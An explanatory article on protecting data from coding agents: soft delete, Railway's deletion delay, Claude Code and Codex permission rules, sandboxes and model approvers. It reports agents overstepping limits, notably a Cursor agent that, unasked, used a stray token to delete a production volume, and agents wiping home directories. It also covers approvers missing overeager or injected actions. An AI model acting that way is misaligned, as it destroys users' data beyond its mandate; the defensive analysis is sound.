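Alex B argues that marking rows as deleted instead of removing them causes more trouble than it is worth. He estimates that nobody will ever read 99% of these rows, yet developers must account for them in every query, index and change to the table's structure. In one case, Terraform worked badly with a service's API and deleted and recreated records on every run, which eventually left millions of soft-deleted rows. Large numbers of these rows also slow down restoring the database from a backup.

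For a new project, he would first try an archive table. A trigger, which is a function that the database runs when a certain event occurs, copies each row to the archive just before PostgreSQL deletes it:

```
CREATE TRIGGER keep_copy
  BEFORE DELETE ON users
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION copy_to_archive();
```

The function stores the row as JSON, a text format for structured data, along with the table's name and the time. The deletion then goes ahead, so Ana's email address becomes available again, queries need no filter and foreign keys work as usual. The trigger also runs when somebody types a `DELETE` in `psql` and when a cascade deletes related rows.

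Alex B's function also records which deletion started a cascade, so that support staff can find the documents deleted along with a particular user. It stores this in a setting that lasts until the transaction ends, so if one transaction deletes two users, the archive lists the second user's documents under the first user's deletion. This could mislead someone trying to restore the documents.

The argument for keeping marked rows in place is that they are easier to restore. A marked row still has its identifier and its links to other rows, and one update restores it. An archived row has to be converted from JSON and reinserted into a table whose columns may have changed. Dashbit considers marking useful when deleted data should remain under the same constraints and foreign keys, but prefers triggers for a general trash or an audit record.

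Neither method reverses what an application did outside the database. Closing an account may have cancelled a subscription with another company, and clearing `deleted_at` doesn't restart it. One of Alex B's teams eventually scrapped its code for restoring records and instead recreated them through the ordinary API, which also checked the old data against current rules.

The archive table seems the better default protection against a coding agent's stray `DELETE`, because it works no matter which program sends the command. Marking rows as deleted suits applications whose users often undo their own deletions. Both methods usually keep the deleted data in the same database as the original data, so neither helps if somebody deletes the underlying disk.

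### Railway's 48-hour wait

Railway is a hosting service that runs applications and databases. Its databases keep their files on volumes, which are disks that stay in place when the software using them restarts. Railway introduced a 48-hour waiting period for deleted projects after many customers who had deleted projects by mistake asked its staff to restore them (Railway, 2025). It later extended the waiting period to volumes.

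Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when somebody deletes a volume in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects:

1. The user stages the deletion, which adds it to a list of changes to review, and then deploys the list. Railway checks that the user can access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if the account has it.
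2. Railway starts a workflow in Temporal, a program for running long processes. Temporal keeps a history of each step, so the wait can continue after a server crashes or restarts.
3. The workflow calculates the time 48 hours ahead, stores it in the volume's `deletedAt` field and emails the administrators.
4. The workflow waits. If somebody cancels the deletion, it clears `deletedAt` and restores the volume.
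5. If nobody cancels within 48 hours, a second workflow detaches the volume from the services that use it and has the host machine destroy the data.
6. Railway then deletes its own record of the volume or marks the record as deleted. A marked record is only history at this point, because the data is gone.

The `deleted_at` column in the users table records when a deletion took place, while Railway's `deletedAt` initially holds the time a deletion is scheduled for. If the deletion workflow fails, it clears `deletedAt` and reports the error.

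By default, the Railway function that starts the 48-hour wait deletes the volume immediately. To get the delay, each caller must request it and supply both the user and the identifier of the staged change.

Qlik, which makes data-analysis software, gives customers 14 days to restore a deleted app. But Qlik's *App deletion lifecycle events and soft-delete recovery* states that this applies only to apps more than 45 minutes old, so an agent that creates an app and deletes it half an hour later cannot get it back. It also states that a restored app permanently loses its tags, notes and alerts.

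### A customer deletes the wrong volume

Railway's customers could also delete volumes through its API, which lets programs send requests to the service. Until late April 2026, the API operation `volumeDelete` deleted a volume immediately.

antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported an accident of this kind on Railway's support forum. On April 13, a PostgreSQL service would not start because it had two volumes attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them with `volumeDelete`, but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. The 48-hour window in the documentation for volumes applied only to the dashboard, and the API bypassed it. Railway's staff therefore knew about the difference at least a week before a coding agent caused a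 much more public loss.

### The founder's account of the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours later, before the hosting service Railway had recovered the data.

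According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, the secret text that authorizes requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used `curl`, a command-line program for sending web requests, to send Railway this instruction:

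```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's API required no confirmation. The backups he could see in Railway disappeared too. He blames this on Railway storing them in the same volume, and quotes its documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

His most recent usable backup was three months old. He restored it, but when people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, his customers, the rental companies, had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

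Crane holds Cursor and Railway responsible. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and his project included written safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. He stresses that he was using Anthropic's flagship model, because he expected people to reply that a better model would have avoided the mistake. He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message, and to store backups separately from the data.

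### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume identifier. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless asked, and acknowledged that deleting a volume was worse than a forced push.

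This reply does not show why the model chose the command, although Crane and several news reports call it a confession. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the conversation, which includes the result of the action and the user's reaction. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, even attributes the words to Crane.

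Some of the agent's reply fits other evidence. The code in Abdelwahab's article looks up a volume by both a volume identifier and an environment identifier, which suggests that several environments can share a volume identifier. The agent's request contained only the volume identifier, so it did not limit the deletion to staging. An agent that assumed the deletion would affect only staging could have sent this request, but the claim that this agent assumed so comes only from its own reply.

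The instruction it quoted covered Git commands, not API requests to delete a disk. The instruction's purpose clearly applied, but a permission rule with the same wording would not have matched the request.

### Railway's account and the recovery

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms for Railway that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete`, and that the API carried out the request as it would have for any program with a valid token. He also confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

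Abdelwahab disagrees with Crane about the backups. Besides the backups that customers schedule, Railway keeps its own copies at another site in case of hardware failure or a disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the API call also deleted the records of the backups, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, based on what he saw there and what he had read in the documentation.

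Crane also writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that the token creation process did not make this choice clear and that the token in this incident had the widest access possible. A token limited to the production project would have protected Crane's other projects, but might still have been able to delete the production project's volume. Crane also wanted to restrict which operations a token could perform, and these limits do not do that.

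On April 27, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Earlier reports, including Jacobs's, are out of date in describing three months of data as permanently lost. Like Grigorev, Crane could not restore the data himself and had to wait for the provider's staff.

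Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (May 1, 2026) announces that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well.

This change would very probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost two days left to cancel it. His service might still have gone down for a while, but he would not have needed the old backup.

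Abdelwahab writes that the same problem cannot happen again, but this is true only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening and nobody notices by Sunday evening, Railway destroys the data.

### Checking every interface

A safeguard on one interface does not protect the others. For volume deletions in the dashboard, Railway required an administrator, showed the change for review, sent an email and waited 48 hours. Through the API, anyone with a valid token could delete a volume immediately. Coding agents work mainly by running commands, so they are more likely to use an API than a dashboard, and may use the best-protected interface least.

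A library that marks rows as deleted with a `deleted_at` column protects the application's users from their own mistakes, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting rows directly through `psql`. A safeguard covers more if every deletion request has to pass through it, as with a trigger in the database, deletion protection enforced by the provider, or a delay built into the code that destroys a volume.

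Railway's wait before permanent deletion applies only when somebody deletes a volume. If an agent runs `DROP TABLE users`, the volume remains, so the wait never starts.

*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash in Roboflow, a service for building computer-vision models. Users can delete and restore items from the dashboard, the API, the Python library and the command line. Customers can control who may trash or restore each type of item. But anyone who can empty the trash, including an agent, can permanently delete items before the 30 days are up.

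Before giving an agent access to a hosting service, a team can create a test volume, delete it through each interface the agent could use, and try to restore it each time. This is more reliable than reading one page of documentation. Railway's page on volumes described deletion as reversible for 48 hours, while its page on the API described it as permanent.

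## Allow and deny lists in coding agents

A trash directory or a 48-hour wait limits the damage after a deletion. Permission rules apply before the harness starts a command. Claude Code and Codex use similar allow and deny lists but interpret them differently.

### From a command to a decision

Claude Code keeps its rules in settings files. A rule consists of a tool name followed by a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that start with `npm test`. The `*` stands for any text, including spaces. A pattern without a `*` matches one exact command.

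Claude Code first splits each command line the model proposes into separate commands at operators such as `&&`, `;` and the pipe, so `npm test && rm -rf build` becomes two commands. According to Anthropic, a line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed, and a single command that matches a deny rule blocks the whole line. Claude Code also ignores certain prefixes that only affect how a program runs, treating `timeout 30 npm test` as `npm test`.

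Claude Code parses commands cautiously. A line can begin by setting an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. Claude Code ignores any such setting when it checks deny and ask rules, but when it checks allow rules, it ignores only those on a list of safe ones. If it can't fully parse a line, or the line is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.

Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, that it runs without asking, even if the user has set no rule for them. `find` is also on the list, but it can delete the files it finds if given the `-delete` option. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running `find` with that option, even if the user has allowed `find *`.

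Claude Code then compares each remaining command with the deny, ask and allow rules, in that order. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens, and in Manual mode the user has to decide. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. An allow list can therefore grow from quick decisions that nobody reviews later.

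In Codex, a rule applies to commands that start with the words it lists. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, gives three possible decisions: `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`. Codex splits simple chains of commands much as Claude Code does, so a rule that allows `git add` does not approve `git add . && rm -rf /`, because Codex evaluates `rm -rf /` separately. It treats more complicated scripts as a single command, so an allow rule for one part cannot approve the rest.

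An allow rule permits more in Codex than in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it lets a command run without asking the user for approval. In Codex, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a user who copies an allow list from Claude Code to Codex may grant more than intended. Codex also assumes `allow` if a rule doesn't state a decision, so someone who writes a rule for a dangerous command and leaves out the decision has approved the command.

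### When two rules match

Suppose a team wants to permit only the safer kind of forced push. It denies `git push *` and allows `git push --force-with-lease *`. Claude Code refuses both kinds, because it checks deny rules first and doesn't prioritize more specific rules. The team has to write a narrower deny rule instead. Codex would also refuse both, since it applies the most restrictive decision when several rules match.

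Some programs, such as the lesser-known coding agent Claw, let users set permissions for individual agents that override the general ones. Claw's documentation shows a general rule that requires approval for `git push` and a rule for the "build" agent that allows it, so that agent can push without asking. In Claude Code, the ask rule would take precedence. A team that moves its rules from one program to another should check the order of precedence as well as the syntax.

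Rules can also come from several files. In Claude Code, a deny rule in the user's, the project's or the organization's settings overrides an allow rule in any of the others. If a downloaded project includes its own rules, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately but ignores the allow rules until the user trusts the folder. Otherwise, a stranger could use a project's settings to approve commands on the user's computer.

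Users can add scripts called hooks, which inspect a command before it runs. A hook can block a command that the rules allow, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Mods, a type of add-on that users install, are an exception. If the user has no organization-managed settings and isn't logged in with a Team or Enterprise account, a mod can approve a command that a deny rule refuses.

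### Five commands and one set of rules

The following rules for Claude Code belong to a small project:

```
"permissions": {
  "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)", "Bash(git push --force *)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(./cleanup.sh)"]
}
```

The project's script `cleanup.sh` contains the line `rm -rf build results`. The table shows what happens to five commands in Manual mode.

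| Command | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow `npm test *` | Runs |
| `git push --force-with-lease origin feature` | Ask `git push *` | Waits for the user |
| `git push --force origin feature` | Deny `git push --force *` | Refused |
| `rm -rf build` | Deny `rm *` | Refused |
| `./cleanup.sh` | Allow `./cleanup.sh` | Runs and deletes both directories |

The second result depends on the space before the `*`, which makes `git push --force *` match only when `--force` is a complete word. Without the space, `git push --force*` would also match `--force-with-lease`, and Claude Code would refuse the conditional overwrite as well as the unconditional one. In Anthropic's example, `ls*` matches the unrelated program `lsof`, but `ls *` does not.

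The third command matches both a deny rule and an ask rule, and the deny rule takes precedence. The last two commands use the same program to delete `build`. Claude Code blocks the one that deletes only `build` but allows the one that also deletes `results`.

Codex compares whole words, so it doesn't confuse `--force` with `--force-with-lease`. The rule for forced pushes could look like this:

```
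prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
  decision = "forbidden",
  justification = "Use --force-with-lease and name the commit.",
  match = ["git push --force origin feature"],
  not_match = ["git push --force-with-lease origin feature"],
)
```

The last two entries are tests that Codex checks when it loads the file, so a mistake in the pattern shows up before the rule takes effect. Users can also run `codex execpolicy check` to see how the rules would apply to a command. Codex may include the justification in its rejection message, and OpenAI recommends using it to suggest an alternative.

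A Codex pattern matches only commands that start with the same words in the same order, so a rule about a single flag covers fewer commands than it appears to. Adding a second rule that prompts for every `git push` protects more reliably.

### A rule reads text, but the harm is in the effect

The cleanup script has the same gap as `make clean`. Permission rules are basically limited because they check the text of a command, while the harm depends on what the command does. If somebody adds `results` to the script, the command is still `./cleanup.sh`, so the same rule still allows it.

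Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, Claude Code applies rules about files to its own editing tools and to shell commands it recognizes, but not to a Python script that opens files itself.

Even when a command contains no script, its text may not show which files it will delete. 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, which relays a TechRadar report, describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One task was to rebuild a test folder that contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere. When Claude Code cleared the folder, it followed the links into the developer's real working files. In less than two minutes, it deleted 55,550 files, only about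 7,300 of which were supposed to be deleted.

The story comes from a single user, but the mechanism is plausible. A rule that let the agent clear the test folder would have matched the command, because the command's text could name only that folder.

Deny rules are still useful because a coding agent that deletes the wrong directory is usually making a mistake in an ordinary command, and a rule for that command can catch it. It makes sense to put scripts on the allow list only after somebody has read them, and to have the harness ask the user before running any that delete files. A hook can do more than a pattern because it is a program. For example, it could check a directory's contents before letting the agent remove it.

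### Commands that nobody foresaw

No rule in the example mentions `terraform apply`, so in Manual mode Claude Code would ask the user before running it. The allow list approves a few known commands and leaves everything else to the user. The short deny list next to it only blocks some of the commands that Claude Code would otherwise ask about.

Anthropic describes how a user who dislikes prompts can instead allow all shell commands and add a hook that rejects a few. This is in effect a deny list, so `terraform apply` would run without a prompt unless someone had included it.

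Forgetting to put a harmless command on an allow list therefore only makes the agent stop to ask, while forgetting to put a dangerous command on a deny list may let it delete a database. A complete deny list is hard to write. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used `curl`, which few people would think to list as a way to destroy data.

An allow list interrupts the user whenever the agent wants to run a command that isn't on it. A user who has approved 30 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it, or add a pattern that is much too broad. `Bash(git *)` lets the agent run `git log` and `git status` without asking, but it also approves `git clean -fdx`. Anthropic recommends putting the `*` after the subcommand, as in `git log *`, which limits the rule to that subcommand.

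If nobody is present to answer a permission prompt, the harness needs another default. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses a command instead of prompting. An agent that works overnight with an allow list may then stop early, which is inconvenient but loses no data.

For work on important data, an allow list is the better starting point, with a few deny rules for commands the agent should never run. The harness would ask about those commands anyway, but deny rules also override saved approvals. They still block the commands if a tired user later chooses "don't ask again" for a broad group that includes them.

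### What a sandbox adds

Lecture slides from UT Austin divide an agent's controls into two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Permission rules mostly determine when the agent must ask, while a sandbox limits what it can touch. If a sandboxed script tries to delete a file outside the permitted directories, the operating system blocks the deletion, whatever command started the script.

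By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and confines edits to the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and the user can approve exceptions to both limits. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode instead, which is sensible because there may be no earlier version to restore.

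The default sandbox also makes the project's `.git` directory read-only. That directory holds the commits, so if the agent deleted every other file in the project, only uncommitted work would be lost. OpenAI advises users to commit frequently and to have no uncommitted changes when they hand work to the agent.

In the earlier example, `./cleanup.sh` could still delete `results` inside the project. But if a mistake made the script try to delete the user's photographs, the operating system would stop it. `git push` would need approval because it uses the network.

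The network limit protects cloud resources too. `terraform destroy` cannot delete a database at Amazon if its requests cannot leave the computer. An agent in PocketOS's situation would have had to ask before it could contact Railway. But developers often need network access to install software. If they turn it on without further settings, Codex can reach any address. A separate feature restricts it to a list of domains, but a list that allows reading from a hosting service also allows deleting something there.

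Claude Code can also run shell commands in a sandbox. When the user turns this on, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, because the sandbox limits what they can do. An ask rule for a particular command, such as `git push *`, still produces a prompt. Anthropic recommends using the sandbox and the rules together.

### Full-access modes

Codex has one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI defines full access as `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox, combined with the approval policy `never`, which removes the prompts. A command-line flag with the alias `--yolo` turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

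A user who only wants fewer interruptions doesn't need to give Codex full access. Codex can run with the approval policy `never` and keep its sandbox, so that it does what it can within the sandbox's limits without asking for approval.

People also turn on full access because the sandbox gets in their way. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says Codex could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, so they gave it full access. About 240 gigabytes of data later disappeared from the user's drive. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but the user's reason for granting full access is plausible.

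Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts. Anthropic says to use it only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent can't cause damage. The *Permission Rules* documentation for CodeBuddy, another coding agent, describes a mode with the same name in which deny and ask rules can still block a command.

Organizations can prevent their staff from using these modes. Administrators can disable `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code through managed settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the company's own configuration, which permits only the read-only mode and the mode that limits writing to the workspace, so OpenAI's staff can't select full access.

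### The home directories that GPT-5.6 deleted

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. Soon after, the investor Matt Shumer wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the developer Bruno Lemos then lost an entire production database while using full access. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Lemos had earlier defended the model and blamed the first case on the user's configuration.

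Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated what he called a handful of reports of deletions. According to his explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions happened most often when Codex was in full-access mode without the sandbox or auto review, which has a second model check risky actions. The model tried to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

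`$HOME` normally holds the location of the user's home directory, where most personal files are. Many programs also keep their settings there. Pointing the variable to an empty directory is a reasonable way to test a program without touching the user's settings:

```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
# run the tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary directory and stores its path in `HOME`. If all three lines run in the same shell, the last one deletes only that directory. But the change to `HOME` lasts only as long as that shell. If the agent sends the last line as a separate tool call and the harness starts a new shell for it, `HOME` again refers to the user's real home directory, and `rm` deletes everything in it. Sottiaux's short statement does not specify where the model went wrong, so this is only one possible explanation.

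The example also shows why a permission rule is a poor defence. The text of `rm -rf "$HOME"` is the same whether the command removes an empty directory or ten years of files, so a rule could block both cases but could not distinguish between them.

The default sandbox could have prevented the deletion because it limits writing to the workspace, so the operating system would have blocked deletions outside the project and the temporary directories. Auto review might also have caught the command, but it examines only actions that require approval. Under OpenAI's definition of full access, nothing requires approval, so choosing full access removes both protections.

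Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's case better than it fits Lemos's. Deleting a home directory does not by itself delete a production database unless the database's files are stored there. Sottiaux said only that the `$HOME` mistake was the most common cause. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the mistake "almost always" explains the deletions, which is a stronger claim than the statement Willison quotes.

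Claude Opus 4.8 has made the same type of mistake as OpenAI's models. 24 Kanal's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника*, based on a Tom's Hardware report, describes a developer who wanted a script to clear agents' leftover files from `/tmp`. Claude tested the script and correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target. It then used the same variable for the test and the clean-up afterwards, and deleted the developer's 700-gigabyte home directory while leaving `/tmp` untouched.

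### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes three measures that Sottiaux announced in July. OpenAI would update the developer message that instructs the model in Codex, guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. He said accidental deletions happened "extremely rarely" but should not happen even in full-access mode, and promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

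Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's digest of a report in The Decoder, says that Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and that OpenAI removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. If so, some people who lost files may have given up the sandbox without knowing it.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and gave the models further safety training. Neither summary mentions the promised post-mortem, gives the number of users who lost files or explains exactly how the model came to delete the wrong directory.

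Of these changes, checking the deletion target addresses the `$HOME` mistake most directly, because the harness can look up where the variable points just before the deletion instead of relying on the command's text. Instructions and training make the mistake less likely, but they still depend on the model to write the right command. Restoring the sandbox protects against more than any of these, because it also covers deletions inside scripts that the harness never reads.

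## Approval of commands that no rule settles

Permission rules leave many commands undecided, so an approver has to judge each one. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the approver is the user. Claude Code and Codex can now also pass the decision to a second model.

### How carefully people approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

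Neither percentage shows how carefully users read the prompts. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a user who reads each one carefully will also approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not accept everything. But people often reject a plan because they would do the work differently, and that reason rarely applies to a command such as `npm test`.

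To measure how attentively people review commands before approving them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

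That decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. However, the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. People guarding a real database may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study when it made its own model approver the default.

That approver, a model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so the other 110 got past both.

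### What a model approver receives and returns

A model approver receives the proposed command and part of the conversation, then decides whether to allow or block the command, often giving a reason. It can wrongly allow a dangerous command (a false negative) or wrongly block a harmless one (a false positive). Stricter instructions usually reduce false negatives and increase false positives.

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March, and it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans.

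In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's deny and ask rules first. It lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, and sends most shell commands to the approver, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In this mode it also ignores allow rules that would permit any code to run, such as one for every `python` command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

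The classifier receives the user's messages, the project instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the output of commands, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier cannot always determine where a target came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent deletes job `abc123`, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

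Anthropic has since made an exception for commands that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. The classifier now receives the repository's Git status before it decides on them.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the classifier's own rules into hard and soft blocks. Nothing in the conversation overrides a hard block, but a listed exception or an explicit request from the user overrides a soft one. Forced pushes fall under a soft block, so a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize one, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

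Users can add rules in ordinary prose, but a new list of soft blocks replaces the built-in list unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`, so a user who adds one rule may remove the rule on forced pushes. A restriction typed into the conversation can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, so a deny rule is more dependable.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

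### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second reasons at more length, only about actions the first flagged. Anthropic published error rates from three test sets.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Needless blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
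| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real actions matter most for data loss because they came from sessions in which the agent was trying to help and overstepped. They are also the weakest evidence. The 17% rate represents about nine misses, and its standard 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

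In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), the classifier counted this as consent to a forced push.

These rates are for an early version that ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. In the August study, auto mode missed a smaller share of commands (11%), but those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions often look like ordinary work.

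Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The difference supports auto mode, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of work they did in each.

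### Codex's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a Codex agent asks to go beyond the limits of its sandbox, for example to use the network or write outside the workspace, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user. The limits themselves stay the same as before.

Anything the sandbox already permits, such as `rm -rf results` inside the workspace, runs without review. Claude Code's auto mode would send the same command to the classifier.

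The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the request itself. It can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI notes that it seldom does. Anthropic gives its classifier less. The extra material can help the reviewer establish where a target came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments. When Anthropic tried adding this material, its classifier performed worse on overeager actions.

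When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and not to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer reviews it again and may still refuse it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

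The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of convenience. But if users approve out of habit, some of the other 0.9% may have been dangerous commands that the reviewer was right to stop.

OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure misses. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, a group that includes irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, counting only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and tampering lowers that rate to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that most of the cases it allowed were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

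The figures date from April. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer, which may perform differently.

### Dangerous commands with safe twins

Like permission rules, auto mode and Auto-review usually decide on a command before anyone knows what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In its opening example, `make clean && make` deletes only `build` in one workspace, but in another it deletes the source files and the Git history, because the makefiles differ.

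The YoloFS-Ext test set contains 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool for an ordinary purpose, such as deploying a project, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a file the user did not mention. The harmful code may be in a script, a makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and project files, except that the tool's code is harmless. An approver that blocks a twin's command has therefore made a mistake.

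Wu and colleagues also built an approver called Caper, which decides after the command has run but before its effects become permanent:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off. It records changes to files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or keys, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, which shows what changed inside small text files.
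4. A model reads the report, the command and the conversation, and decides.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

This resembles a dry run, but it shows what the command actually did to the files, including any changes made by scripts it started.

The next table compares approvers that all use the model GPT-5.6 Luna but receive different evidence.

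| What the approver receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

To predict a command's effects, the model read the command and up to 16 files the command referred to. Predicted effects prevented about as much harm as observed ones, since 3.9% and 7.8% are only four and eight tasks. But the approver blocked 63 of the twins when it was given predictions and only one when it was given observations. Predictions often left the approver unsure, and it blocked every twin that used a compiled program because the predicting model could not read those programs.

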